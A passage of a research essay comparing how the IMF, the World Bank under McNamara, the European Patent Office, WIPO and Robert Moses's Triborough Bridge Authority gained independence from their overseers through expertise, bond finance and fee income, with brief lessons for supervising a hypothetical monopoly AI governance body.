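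The pattern fits his theory but has other explanations. A spreading financial crisis leads more countries to ask for loans and also persuades members that the Fund needs more money. In 2009, for example, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies committed $750 billion to the Fund during a global crisis. There have also been only a handful of reviews over several decades. In their later work on Fund lending, Vaubel and the economist Axel Dreher used panel data, which follow many countries over time and help researchers allow for each borrower's circumstances. But data on fifty borrowers before the same review still cover only one review, and often one world crisis. Quotas also pay for loans, not salaries, so an official who wanted a bigger office would gain only indirectly from an increase.

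A more convincing test would compare equally troubled countries to see whether the Fund approved weaker programs when a review was near. Without that evidence, hurry-up lending is plausible but unproven.

### The income crisis of 2006 to 2008

The Fund paid its running costs mainly from the margin between the interest borrowers paid and the interest it owed to the members whose money it lent. Around the start of 2006, Brazil and Argentina repaid their debts to the Fund in full ahead of schedule, and Indonesia and others followed. Few countries needed new loans. The Fund was losing income because the world economy was doing what the Fund was supposed to help it do.

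In 2007 a committee under Andrew Crockett, a former central banker, advised the Fund to stop relying on loan income and to invest the proceeds of a limited gold sale. In 2008 members agreed to a new income model along these lines. The Fund cut several hundred posts and later sold about an eighth of its gold to create an endowment. By the time the sale began in 2009, the global financial crisis had already brought borrowers back. Kentikelenis and colleagues count 129 new loans to 76 countries between 2009 and 2014.

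Officials clearly wanted the IMF to survive, and an endowment would protect it from the next quiet period. But the IMF had cut its staff, which it would not have done if it could enlarge itself at will. Investment income also benefits members, because it weakens the IMF's incentive to lend just to earn interest. And officials could not adopt the plan alone, since selling gold required 85 percent of the votes and the United States could have blocked it.

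### When the largest member intervenes

The political scientist Randall Stone argued that the Fund runs under two sets of rules. In ordinary cases, the staff design programs and the formal procedures apply. When the United States has a strong interest in a borrower, it steps in informally and the staff give way. Other members tolerate this because it is rare and they want the United States to stay. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008) and *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone compared loan conditions across borrowers, using measures such as American aid to gauge American interest. He concluded that the staff usually had wide autonomy, but some borrowers important to the United States received lighter terms in a crisis.

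Stone had to infer most interventions from their results, because informal pressure leaves few records. The collapse of a country that matters to the United States might also hurt many others, which would give the staff their own reason to be lenient. Still, unlike budget-seeking, his account explains why the same staff might treat similar borrowers differently.

In April 2025 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Fund of mission creep, saying that it spent "disproportionate time and resources" on climate change, gender and social issues (Axios, *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank*, 2025). He also called the World Bank's agenda sprawling and unfocused. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, observed that many of his prescriptions were standard for the US Treasury. But the Fund's climate work did not come from staff alone, since its members had approved a trust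 in 2022 to lend for long-term problems, including climate change.

By October 2026 the Fund had moved a long way towards Bessent's position. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reports that it merged its climate and gender units into a broader department and appointed Bessent's former chief of staff, Daniel Katz, to its second-highest post. It also agreed, at American urging, to lend $20 billion to Argentina, whose president is an ally of Donald Trump. Bessent said in April 2026 that the two sides were "very aligned now", but *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that he was still asking for more that October, including closer scrutiny of exchange rates and a freeze or cut in the Executive Board's budget.

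The United States has about 16 percent of the votes, enough to block decisions that need 85 percent but far too few to order a reorganization, so its influence worked mainly through other channels, including money. Members had approved a quota increase in 2023, but it had not taken effect by the spring of 2026, and the Fund was waiting for Congress (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*). Some of the agreement between the United States and the Fund may be genuine. The staff had their own analysis of Chinese industrial policy, for instance, and their report on the United States that year also criticized American tariffs.

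Only some members have to rely on the Fund as their sole expert. The United States can commission a rival forecast, and Kentikelenis and colleagues could check the Fund's claims about its own loans because the documents were open to them. A small borrower's finance ministry can rarely do either in the weeks before its reserves run out. A monopoly AI body could put even its largest members in that ministry's position if they kept no specialists or systems able to test what it told them. Those members would still control votes, funding and appointments, but they would find it harder to know when to use them.

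## The World Bank under Robert McNamara: an ambitious executive head

The IMF's staff draw much of their influence from what they know. The World Bank, which also dates from the Bretton Woods conference, lends mainly for development projects such as dams, farms and schools. It grew enormously under Robert McNamara, its president from 1968 to 1981, so it is a good case for studying how much a single leader can change.

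Robert Cox, a political scientist who had worked for two decades at the International Labour Organization (ILO), thought leadership might matter more than anything else in determining how far an international organization's scope and authority grow. In *The Executive Head* (1969), he suggested that an executive head who protects his own position may also create a small new base of power in world politics. Cox distinguished between being well informed, which a head can achieve by constantly consulting governments, and having the influence to get a government to change its policy.

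In *Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations* (2018), Nina Hall and Ngaire Woods described three kinds of limits that a leader can push against: legal, because the treaty restricts what the organization may do; political, because members can withhold votes and money; and organizational, because staff may not follow. They also warned that it is hard to attribute any result to one person. Most research has followed a few famous heads. Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa (2025), in *Institutionalized authority and personal traits of executive heads in international organizations*, built a database on the heads of 18 organizations because nothing comprehensive existed. McNamara is one of the famous heads, so his career is better evidence of what an executive head can do than of what most of them achieve.

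### Albert Thomas tests the treaty

The ILO's first director, Albert Thomas, was the usual model of a forceful executive head when Cox wrote. Thomas was a French socialist who had run his country's armaments production during the First World War. The ILO, founded in 1919, sets international labor standards. Employers and trade unions vote in it alongside governments, which gave Thomas allies inside member states who did not answer to their foreign ministries.

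When the ILO took up the conditions of farm workers in 1921, the French government objected that the organization's treaty covered only industry. The dispute went to the Permanent Court of International Justice, where Thomas argued the ILO's case in person against his own country's position. In August 1922 the court advised that the ILO could regulate the working conditions of people employed in agriculture. In a second opinion the same day, it advised that the ILO had no authority over methods of agricultural production as such.

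Thomas had tested the legal limit and found out where it was. A member had objected that the farm work was an overreach, but the court found that it was part of the original mandate, so it was not strictly mission creep. The second opinion mattered as much as the first because neither Thomas nor the French government controlled the court.

### Lending by target

McNamara had been president of the Ford Motor Company and then US Secretary of Defense during the Vietnam War, and he managed by numbers in both jobs. *Robert S. McNamara*, the World Bank's own history of his presidency, recounts that one of his first acts was to ask managers for a list of every project the Bank should undertake, regardless of financial, political or economic constraints. He based a five-year plan on that list. In September 1968, five months after he arrived, he proposed to member governments that the Bank double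 its lending. His second plan, in 1973, was 40 percent larger than the first.

New lending commitments rose from about $1 billion a year in 1968 to more than $13 billion in 1981, and the staff grew from 1,600 to 5,700. US consumer prices rose to about 2.6 times their 1968 level over the same period, so lending grew roughly fivefold in real terms. Lending per staff member rose about 40 percent after inflation.

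The targets reached staff through the Bank's planning system. From 1969, a Country Program Paper set out a strategy for each borrower, and individual projects had to fit that strategy. After a reorganization in 1972, regional vice presidents controlled the resources they needed to meet agreed output targets. A manager whose region fell behind had to find more projects, and the Bank urged governments to prepare them faster. According to the Center for Global Development, this unintentionally gave staff and managers an incentive to push money out.

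McNamara also changed what the loans were for. His predecessors had financed mostly power, transport and communications. The Bank made its first loan for family planning in 1970, to Jamaica, and lending for education tripled during his tenure. At the Bank's 1973 annual meeting in Nairobi, he made rural poverty the center of his second plan. Euromoney's *The World Bank* puts that program at $22 billion over five years and reports that he threatened to resign if he did not get his way. Cox had discussed resignation as a weapon four years earlier, and it works only if losing the head would hurt the members.

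Agricultural lending then rose by more than 40 percent, and three in four agricultural projects had components for small farmers. Laborers and landless people benefited indirectly at best, and progress was slowest in sub-Saharan Africa, where the need was greatest.

McNamara's record partly fits public choice theory, in which officials want more money, staff and influence. He got all three, and he resisted attempts by the US Congress to cut his staff's salaries. But he also chose to lend for village schools and small farms, which were slower and took more staff time per dollar than dams and highways. An official who cared only about lending volume would have kept to the large projects. His choice suggests that he meant what he said about poverty, though poverty was also the best argument available for a bigger Bank. Because the Bank's growth served both his concern for the poor and any wish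 for influence throughout his thirteen years there, we cannot tell from his record which mattered more to him.

### Borrowing on other people's credit

The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), sells bonds, so it does not have to ask governments for money each year, as plans on this scale would normally require. McNamara explained this to New York's bond dealers in a May 1969 speech, published as *Address by Mr. Robert S. McNamara, President, World Bank Group* (1969).

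Each member subscribes to a share of the Bank's capital but pays in only a small part of it, promising to pay the rest if the Bank ever cannot meet its debts. In 1969 these uncalled subscriptions came to $20.7 billion, about five times what the Bank owed. The United States' share was $5.7 billion. The treaty forbids the Bank to spend the uncalled money on loans or salaries, so its only use is to reassure bondholders. It reassured them so well that the Bank had recently borrowed in Germany at 6.52 percent, compared with 6.92 percent for bonds of similar maturity guaranteed by a major European government.

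The Bank then lent at a higher rate than it paid for its funds. It paid nothing for the capital that members had already handed over or for its accumulated profits, which together nearly equaled its debt. Because about half of its funds were free and the rest cost 6.2 percent, its average cost was about 3.1 percent, the figure McNamara gave. The Bank charged borrowers 6.5 percent, and the difference paid for its administration and left a profit of about $170 million that year. No parliament had to vote money for the Bank's payroll, although its executive directors, who represent the members, still approved each loan.

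Members did control where the Bank could borrow, because it needed a government's consent to sell bonds in that country's market. When McNamara took over, the US Treasury was refusing permission for large issues, so he looked elsewhere. In nine months the Bank placed $200 million of bonds through one German bank, the Westdeutsche Landesbank, and it found new lenders in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Two thirds of its borrowing in the 1969 financial year came from outside the United States. After the oil price rise of 1973 he turned to the oil exporters, but a development fund he had negotiated with the Shah of Iran failed because Washington opposed it.

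This diversification made the Bank less dependent on the United States, but it still depended on governments, because part of its borrowing now needed Saudi or German consent instead of American consent. McNamara was also recruiting new members. An October 1979 memo in the World Bank's *Chronological files* records that he met the Chinese ambassador in Washington, with only an interpreter present, to discuss how China might join. China took up its membership the following May.

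Members kept control of the guarantee. Under the treaty, the Bank's outstanding loans may not exceed its subscribed capital plus its reserves. In 1969 its loans were far below that ceiling, so McNamara could double lending without asking members for a larger guarantee. As loans accumulated he needed more capital, and an increase required three quarters of the votes. After two years of negotiation he obtained $8.5 billion in 1976, but he was not satisfied. A task force he set up concluded that the Bank needed another $45 billion, and in 1979 the executive directors approved $40 billion. He was also willing to consider relaxing the ceiling, but the idea was not adopted.

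His successors faced the same limit. In 1988 the Reagan administration asked Congress for $14 billion in cash and guarantees as the American share of the next increase. The Heritage Foundation's *World Bank Snookers U.S. Congress Again* (1988) urged Congress to view the request unfavorably. With this form of finance, members give up most of their control over a bank's yearly spending but keep control over its eventual size. They use that control only every several years, and by then the bank already has the staff, borrowers and unfinished projects.

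### The Wapenhans review

Staff had worried since the 1970s that the Bank was sacrificing quality for quantity. McNamara denied it, and according to the Bank's history, appraisals became more rigorous during his presidency. The argument remained unresolved until 1992, when a new president, Lewis Preston, asked a retiring vice president, Willi Wapenhans, to examine the loans then in progress.

The World Bank's *Getting Results* (1993) summarizes his findings. Evaluators had judged 85 percent of completed projects satisfactory in 1981 but only 63 percent in 1991. The share of ongoing projects with major problems had risen from 11 to 20 percent. Critics sometimes merged the two measures. Multinational Monitor (1994), for example, wrote that more than a third of the Bank's $140 billion in projects were failing, which appears to apply the result for one year's completed projects to the whole portfolio.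 But the 20 percent figure may be too low, because it came from the staff running the projects.

Wapenhans blamed an "approval culture". Before the Bank makes a loan, its staff estimate the project's economic return in an appraisal. He found that these estimates were systematically too optimistic and becoming more so. He wrote that staff saw appraisals as "marketing devices" for securing approval and personal recognition (quoted in Probe International's *Export Credit*, 1995). Staff got credit for a loan as soon as it reached the Board, whereas a failure would become apparent years later, often under another manager. The Bank spent an average of 12 staff weeks a year supervising each project, only four of them in the field.

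Bondholders had no reason to object. The borrowing country's government guaranteed each loan, so the Bank was repaid even if a project such as an irrigation canal failed. In 1993 its credit rating was still AAA. Investors were checking whether the Bank could repay them, so their confidence was almost no evidence that its projects worked. A monopoly AI body that financed itself with bonds would have the same problem, because its lenders would care much more about its income than about the safety of its systems.

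It is less clear how much of the decline McNamara caused. Projects take years to complete, so those that evaluators examined in 1981 dated from his presidency, and most of them did well. Many of those examined in 1991 were probably approved after he left. In a memo in the World Bank's *EXC* archive folder on the review, the head of its East Asia region wrote that the share of staff time on a project that came after appraisal had fallen from two thirds a decade earlier to less than half by 1992. That shift happened under McNamara's successors. The targets and career incentives he introduced may have outlasted his presidency, but later managers could have changed them.

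Economic conditions had also worsened for borrowers. Wapenhans's team studied 1,715 projects and found that each percentage-point rise in international interest rates was associated with a two-point fall in the likelihood of success, as was each one-point drop in the borrower's own growth rate. The Los Angeles Times' *World Bank Reports Sour Projects* reported that the team mostly blamed bad economic conditions. In 1994 the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed the same findings and emphasized poor design and management, which it linked to an underlying preoccupation with new lending. The two readings are partly compatible. A recession can cause a well-designed project to fail, but the appraisals should have allowed for bad years, and Wapenhans found that they gave too little attention to risk.

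Member states had encouraged the habit too. Wapenhans told Preston that staff thought both the Board and management were more interested in new lending than in results. Preston repeated the point to the Board's audit committee, adding that borrowers and the wider international community also expected loans. One member of the review team wanted the report to include a sentence that would let management tell the directors "that they too must change". The Bank's principals wanted to approve loans, and inflated forecasts made that easier, so the case differs from the standard example of slack, in which an agent deceives its principals with such forecasts.

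The reforms that followed included a Board committee on development effectiveness and separate ratings for a project's initial quality and its supervision. The portfolio improved slightly in the 1992 financial year, largely because managers restructured, canceled or closed the worst projects. Campaigners were unconvinced, and the Environmental Defense Fund's *CSIS Study Critical Of World Bank, Other Development Banks* argued that a later reorganization had strengthened the approval culture by giving more power to country managers, who were under the most pressure to lend quickly. *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, credits the review with lasting improvements, though the group concedes that three decades later the Bank still lacks good measures of what its work achieves for whole countries.

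### Congress and Vietnam

The Bank's poorest members could not afford IBRD loans, so they borrowed from its soft-loan arm, the International Development Association (IDA), which charges no interest and allows 35 to 40 years for repayment. Loans on those terms don't earn the interest that bondholders must be paid, so IDA depends on contributions that richer governments renegotiate every few years. McNamara was good at raising these contributions, which grew from $400 million a year in the second round to $4 billion a year in the sixth, although inflation accounted for a good part of the increase.

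McNamara was in a weaker position when raising this money than when selling bonds. On 30 October 1979 he wrote to West Germany's finance minister asking him to raise his country's share of the sixth round from 12 to 12.5 percent. Although his organization was lending billions, he explained in detail how Germany might split the extra payment equally between 1981 and 1982 if that was easier than finding the money in 1980.

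The United States was the largest contributor, and Congress had to approve its payments. In 1978 IDA had agreed to lend to Vietnam, a member of the Bank since reunification. Many in Congress wanted no American money to go there, even indirectly. The House was already inclined to cut funding. On 18 July 1979 it voted 219 to 196 for an amendment by Clarence Long, a Maryland Democrat, that took $144.9 million from the payment to the IBRD, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 319*. Voteview also records a vote to bar the use of IDA funds for Vietnam.

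The Bank could not accept a contribution that excluded a particular member, so if that restriction had become law, IDA might have lost the whole American payment. Other donors' shares were also at risk, because they had tied them to the American one. McNamara wrote to Long that autumn to assure him that the Bank would not lend to Vietnam in the 1980 financial year. He based this on doubts about Vietnam's economic policies, since the treaty allows the Bank to consider only economic grounds.

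The doubts may have been sincere, but a president confident of his funding would not have needed to put them in a letter to a congressman. A committee chairman in one member's legislature had obtained a promise about lending to another member, without a vote by the Bank's directors. This is closer to capture than to control by the members as a whole. The same president and staff ran both arms of the Bank, so Congress could put pressure on McNamara through IDA despite the independence that bonds gave the IBRD.

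McNamara kept his job. Members have sometimes removed an executive head or refused a new term, but in 1979 the United States got what it wanted by threatening the budget.

### Who asked for the new tasks?

Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, gave the best-known account of its mission creep in *Foreign Affairs* in 2001. By then the Bank was working on the environment, corruption, AIDS, legal reform and postwar reconstruction alongside its older projects. Einhorn argued that its mission had become too complex to manage, and that it was taking on problems beyond any institution's operational capacity. She thought narrowing the mission was more important than finding better managers.

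The usual reply, which is largely true, is that members asked for most of these tasks. A 1989 US law, for example, barred the American director from supporting projects with significant environmental effects unless an assessment was available in advance. When Treasury Secretary Bessent called the Bank's agenda sprawling in 2025, he was complaining partly about work that earlier American governments had demanded.

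However, the members who asked for a task were often not the ones who had to carry it out. Preston's 1992 memo warned that borrowers saw the Bank's priorities as "driven by our concerns rather than their realities". He thought each initiative was important but that staff applied them too routinely, to all projects, with little regard for what a particular country could manage. This resembles the universal formulas that Barnett and Finnemore described. A few donors could prompt a new requirement, which the Bank's procedures then extended to every borrower.

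In at least one important case, the initiative came from the president. Late in his tenure, McNamara proposed structural adjustment loans, which gave governments money in return for changes to their economic policies rather than for a particular project. Some executive directors thought a long-term lender shouldn't provide such short-term support, and others thought it intruded on countries' affairs. They agreed only after the Bank assured them that the program would be short-lived. McNamara left in 1981, and the loans became a major part of the Bank's work over the following decade. The directors approved them one at a time and could have stopped at any point. In 1993, about a quarter of the Bank's lending was still tied to policy reform.

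## The European Patent Office: an organization that lives on its own fees

Under Robert McNamara, the World Bank sold bonds to fund most of its lending without yearly votes of money, but its soft loans still depended on national parliaments. The European Patent Office (EPO) lives on fees from its customers, so it needs neither lenders nor government contributions. It examines inventions and grants patents, which let the holder stop others from using an invention for a limited time. The EPO reports that it had 6,195 staff at the end of 2025. Its 39 member states supervise it through an Administrative Council, which appoints the president, approves the budget and sets the fees.

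### Fees before and after the grant

An applicant pays the EPO separate fees to file an application, to have the office search for earlier inventions, to have it examine the application, and to receive the patent. While the application is pending, the applicant also pays a yearly renewal fee, all of which the EPO keeps. After the grant, the holder usually pays renewal fees to the national patent office of each country where they want protection, and those offices pass a share to the EPO. The treaty lets the Council set that share at up to 75 percent (EPO, *Article 39 Payments by the Contracting States in respect of renewal fees*), and the Council fixed it at 50 percent for the long term (EPO 1984).

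The EPO's *Financial Statements 2025* gives the result:

| Source of fee income, 2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Filing, search, examination, grant and other procedures | 977 |
| Renewals on pending applications | 666 |
| The EPO's share of national renewals | 721 |
| Renewals on "unitary" patents, which cover many EU countries at once | 21 |
| Searches for national offices and others | 61 |
| **Total** | **2,446** |

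The office had €493 million left after paying its staff and running costs, and investment gains raised the year's profit to €1.48 billion. It expected to owe €17.0 billion in pensions and other benefits, and held €14.7 billion in a reserve for them and another €5.5 billion in a treasury fund. A year earlier, its liabilities had exceeded its assets by €2.7 billion. Most of the improvement since then came from a new estimate of what the benefits would cost. The EPO's *Key achievements* projects a surplus of €4.2 billion over 20 years, but warns that inflation or weak markets could change this.

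The treaty requires the Council to set fees high enough to balance the budget. If fees fall short, member states must make up the difference, and they also jointly guarantee the pensions. The reserves therefore protect national treasuries as well as the office, so even a strict finance ministry has a reason to want them.

### A council of patent officials

The Council, not any national parliament, votes on the EPO's budget, and it can also change the fees. Fish & Richardson's *European Patent Office to Raise Key Official Fees Effective April 1, 2026* reports that most fees rose by about 5 percent under a Council decision. The members therefore have the usual budgetary powers but a different incentive to use them. A government that cuts an ordinary international organization's budget saves some of its own money, whereas cutting the EPO's budget would produce a larger surplus or lower patent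 fees.

Many of the delegates also run national patent offices. Jesper Kongstad, who chaired the Council during the worst of the conflict described below, headed the Danish office. Benoît Battistelli had run the French office and chaired the Council before he became the EPO's president.

These national offices pass on half of each renewal fee to the EPO and keep the rest, which in 2025 came to roughly €261 million for Germany, €86 million for France and €0.4 million for Malta. A member state gets no renewal income from an application until the EPO grants it, so a delegate whose office relies on this money has a reason to favor a president who speeds up grants.

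If stricter examination cut the number of patents in force by a tenth, and renewal income fell in proportion, Germany would lose about €26 million a year. Companies that no longer had to challenge or work around doubtful patents would gain, but they have no vote on the Council. Delegates may still care about quality, partly because a reputation for weak patents would eventually drive applicants away. But the loss of income would come sooner and be easier to measure.

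### Battistelli's presidency

Battistelli took office in July 2010 and began ambitious reforms. In November 2012 he adopted new rules for internal investigations on his own authority. The EPO staff representatives' *Guidelines for Investigations at the EPO (Circular No. 342)* (2016) objected that the rules did not adequately protect the rights of people under investigation. Their earlier paper, *Governance of the EPO* (2014), argued that his reforms seemed designed mainly to strengthen the president against the Council and the staff. In June 2014 the Council nevertheless extended his term by three years, to June 2018.

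The most serious dispute concerned the boards of appeal, which hear challenges to the office's decisions and so need to be independent of it. In December 2014 Battistelli barred a board member from the office's premises, and the Council then suspended the member. Investigators suspected him of defaming the office under pseudonyms. The activist website Techrights (2016) published a translation of a German news report that said the investigators had installed keyloggers, which record what people type, on publicly accessible computers at the office.

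Two judicial bodies restrained the president, Battistelli, more firmly than the Council did. The treaty protects board members from dismissal by the president, and the Council can remove one only if the Enlarged Board of Appeal, the highest of the boards, proposes it. Intellectual Property Watch's *EPO Still In Turmoil As Supervisory Body Backs Dismissal Of High-Level Staff* (2015) reproduces the Council's request for such a proposal. The Enlarged Board declined. Its decision, *Art. 23 1/16* (2016), held that Battistelli's position amounted to a threat of disciplinary action against the Enlarged Board's members, and that the Council had not clearly distanced itself from him. In December 2017 the ILO's administrative tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international organizations, ordered the EPO to reinstate the suspended member.

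The Council did push back in 2016. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Growing pressure on EPO president Benoit Battistelli ahead of AC meeting* (2016) relays another blog's report that in February he rejected a draft of its demands, questioned their legal basis and walked out of the meeting. On 16 March the Council adopted a resolution, and the EPO Administrative Council's *147th meeting of the Administrative Council of the European Patent Organisation* (2016) gives the text. It asked Battistelli to:

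- make disciplinary proceedings fair and visibly so, and consider outside review or mediation;
- inform the Council before taking further disciplinary decisions;
- rewrite the rules on investigations and discipline;
- reach an agreement with both staff unions at the same time, without preconditions;
- propose reforms of the boards of appeal by June;
- propose ways to strengthen the Council's own secretariat and clarify its position.

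The last request points to a weakness in the Council's supervision, since the Council needed proposals from the president to get independent staff of its own. In the resolution, the Council also asked the unions to accept the importance of "firm and fair disciplinary procedures".

Battistelli met these demands unevenly. The boards of appeal gained the most, and they now have their own president, who meets other courts on their behalf (Reddie & Grose, *EPO Board of Appeal Activity*, 2026). But *European Patent Office* (Kirsch, 2016) reported that the Council had not revoked any of the disciplinary decisions that had annoyed it. In October 2016 staff welcomed the withdrawal of unpopular proposals on discipline, which suggests that the rewriting of the disciplinary rules had not gone as they hoped. The larger union had still not signed an agreement when Battistelli left at the end of his extended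 term.

The office had a substantial defense. At the same meeting in March 2016, the Council said it was pleased with the office's "excellent results" in production and productivity. The ILO tribunal also upheld several disciplinary decisions. In one case, the tribunal found that a staff member's conduct was serious and had harmed a colleague's health, and that the penalty was not disproportionate, according to Kluwer Patent Blog's *ILO Administrative Tribunal dismisses complaints against EPO president*. Even EPO-FLIER, a staff newsletter that accused Battistelli of institutionalized bullying, acknowledged in *Status of EPO disciplinary cases* (2018) that the tribunal had decided only a few of the cases in two of its sessions in favor of the accused.

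### Did cooperation money buy votes?

Critics claim that Battistelli kept his majority by paying for projects in small member states, which normally have one vote each, the same as Germany. The EPO does make such payments, and they are legal. In 2025 it spent €13.3 million on cooperation with national offices and concluded 39 bilateral cooperation agreements. The money supports shared work such as patent searches.

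An equal split would come to about €340,000 per member. That would hardly matter to Germany, but it is close to what Malta or San Marino kept from renewal fees that year. Small sums could therefore matter to some voting members. However, the actual division may be quite different, and these figures date from long after Battistelli left.

Techrights (2025) alleges "buying elections" but offers no proof that anyone traded money for votes. Supporting the charge would require evidence that payments followed votes, or that officials threatened to withhold payments from a delegation that opposed the president. Small states may instead have backed him because he gave them useful help, without anyone needing to mention votes. That is a weaker charge than bribery, but such help could still make supervision less strict.

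António Campinos succeeded Battistelli in July 2018. The EPO reports that applications passed 200,000 for the first time in 2025, and that productivity in granting patents was 3.7 percent higher than in 2024. Conflict over money has continued. In 2025 the staff committee complained that the office was using over-cautious financial assumptions to justify cutting staff benefits, even though its finances were excellent. Fee income had made the organization secure, but its employees still felt insecure. That income also gave the president more freedom from governments, and he used some of that freedom against his own staff. It would therefore be misleading to treat "the secretariat" as a group with a single interest.

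### WIPO's computers

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, also gets most of its revenue from fees. It runs systems through which people can apply to protect inventions, trademarks and designs in many countries at once. WIPO reports in its accounts that fees for these services made up 91.6 percent of its revenue in 2016.

In March 2012 the US Treasury's sanctions office blocked a payment for computers that WIPO was supplying to North Korea. WIPO had sent similar equipment to Iran. Miranda Brown, strategic adviser to WIPO's director-general, Francis Gurry, alerted the US mission in Geneva. She testified in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Establishing Accountability at the World Intellectual Property Organization* (2016) that Gurry had told her North Korea was a member like any other and deserved technical help.

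WIPO hired a Swedish detective, Stig Edqvist, and an American sanctions lawyer, John Barker, to investigate. Intellectual Property Watch's *Review Of WIPO Shipments To Iran, North Korea Issued* summarizes their findings. The shipments went back to at least 2000 and 2001, years before Gurry became director-general. WIPO had never specifically mentioned them in its reports to members on technical assistance, and until May 2012 it had no procedure for checking them against UN sanctions. Much of the equipment was ordinary office hardware, but the North Korean shipment included a network security device under strict American export controls. Edqvist and Barker wrote that they "simply cannot fathom" how WIPO had convinced itself that most members would approve.

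Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Sanctions Committee Finds No Violation In WIPO Shipments To North Korea* (2012) reports a milder view from the UN's own sanctions committee, which found no breach but thought WIPO should have consulted it first. Brown later testified that WIPO staff had told her the computers were in return for North Korea's support for Gurry's election. Her account is hearsay, Gurry denied it, and Edqvist and Barker found no evidence for it.

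The members got a remedy for the shipments within months, when WIPO introduced legal checks and stopped sending computers, but they did much less about its leadership. Gurry refused to let Brown and a deputy, James Pooley, testify to Congress in 2012, and two years later the members re-elected him by consensus. Pooley told Congress that Australia, Gurry's home country, had pressed for his re-election while the United States stood aside. In 2015 the US State Department withheld 15 percent of its contribution over WIPO's treatment of whistleblowers. Fox News' *Patent scandal US outmaneuvered on UN agency investigation* put this at $375,000, but Congressman Brad Sherman's rough estimate, a member of Congress's annual pay, was less than half that. Sherman told the hearing that Washington had "limited leverage" because WIPO got most of its money from fees. In October 2016 the members' committee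 responsible for staff matters unanimously closed the cases against Gurry, according to WIPO (2016).

Fee income explains why the American financial threat was weak, but not why the other members re-elected Gurry, since they could have chosen another director-general without spending anything. The most effective control in the episode was American power over a bank transfer, which did not depend on WIPO's budget or voting rules.

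### Does own revenue make organizations freer?

Two cases cannot establish a general effect, and the wider research addresses it only indirectly. Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, tracked the funding and staffing of 15 UN agencies over time. Agencies that received more voluntary contributions later had more staff. But when voluntary contributions made up a larger share of an agency's income, the share of its staff on permanent contracts later fell. Staff without permanent contracts have more reason to worry about displeasing whoever funds their jobs, so this is evidence that insecure funding can reduce a secretariat's autonomy. Ege and Bauer did not test fees separately, so their results do not show that fees increase autonomy. Fees are usually steadier than donations, but they also depend on customers.

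*Resourcing International Organizations* (Goetz and Patz, 2017) reviewed a set of studies and concluded that the effects of new funding sources on organizations' power over their financiers were "far from clear-cut". Private donors, for instance, gain influence when they can earmark what they give. Credit-rating agencies affect how much development banks can borrow, and have shifted the banks' lending away from what their founders intended. Organizations that reduce their dependence on governments may therefore come to depend on someone else. The EPO depends on the companies that file many applications, and they probably care more about speed, price and predictable decisions than about how the president treats a staff union.

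Ege et al. (2022) note that scholars still disagree about how to observe and compare the influence of international bureaucracies.

### Members who profit from the body they supervise

A supervising government that pays dues to an organization can save money by shrinking it. If customers fund the organization through fees, shrinking it saves the government nothing, a problem the United States had with WIPO. If the government also keeps a share of the fees, as at the EPO, it can lose money by restraining the organization. Tolls gave New York's Triborough Bridge Authority an independent income too, but the EPO's supervisors also have a direct stake in the fees.

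The Council's conduct in March 2016 partly fits this explanation. It criticized Battistelli's treatment of staff, which it could do without losing renewal income, and praised the output that produced that income. But governments might also have praised the output because applicants had long wanted faster decisions.

The pattern of opposition fits less well. In an anonymous comment on Intellectual Property Watch's *EPO Staff Welcome Withdrawal Unpopular Disciplinary Proposals* (2016), a reader wrote that Switzerland, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands had been especially insistent that Battistelli take no decisions in pending disciplinary cases. If that is right, some of his strongest critics earned a lot from renewal fees. At 2025 levels, those four countries would keep about €236 million a year, nearly a third of all the renewal income that members retain. Shared income evidently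 did not stop them from objecting to how staff were treated. It may have more effect on decisions that could reduce the income itself, such as how strictly to examine applications, or on small offices with few other funds.

A monopoly AI body could create the same conflict of interest if it sold access to its systems and divided the proceeds among its members. Governments would lose revenue whenever they voted to delay a release or shut down a profitable service for safety reasons. Paying members a fixed sum, regardless of sales, would weaken the incentive to vote against such measures. So would sending the money to national treasuries and barring the officials who supervise the body, and their agencies, from receiving any of it.

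## The Triborough Bridge Authority: tolls, bonds and Robert Moses

The European Patent Office has fee income and 39 member states that often disagree. New York's Triborough Bridge Authority also had its own income, but a single state legislature could change the law that created it. Although it was a city agency and not an international organization, it is a hard test of how much independence an agency can gain from money and expertise. Robert Moses ran it from 1934 to 1968, under five mayors, and for most of that time none of them controlled him. He had the tolls from its bridges and a near monopoly on the plans and engineers that large public works required.

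The best-known account is Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974), a critical biography of Moses whose conclusions historians still dispute. Moses helped set up the authority in 1933 to finish a stalled bridge between Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens, but he did not get a seat on its board. When the incoming mayor, Fiorello La Guardia, wanted him as parks commissioner, Moses demanded control of Triborough as well. According to Caro's serialized version in the *New Yorker*, he also offered to draft the bills for two more bridge authorities.

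### How debt kept the authority alive

A government that builds a bridge usually borrows on its own credit and repays the loan from taxes. An authority sells revenue bonds, which it repays from tolls. Moses copied this model from the Port of New York Authority, which New York and New Jersey had founded in 1921. Owen Gutfreund explains why elected officials liked it during the Depression in Ballon and Jackson's *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, a 2007 collection of essays. Officials got a bridge for little money up front, the bonds needed no voter approval, and the debt did not count towards the city's or the state's borrowing limits.

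The arrangement was supposed to be temporary, since an authority was meant to dissolve once its tolls had paid off its bonds. Moses made it last in four steps:

1. He obtained the power to issue new bonds, both to replace old ones and to pay for further projects.
2. He used that power before the old debt ran out, so there were always bonds outstanding and the authority never reached the point of dissolving.
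3. He put the authority's powers, such as setting tolls and controlling the revenue, into its contracts with the people who bought the bonds.
4. The US Constitution forbids states to pass any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". The legislature had granted those powers by statute, but it could no longer simply repeal them while the bonds were unpaid.

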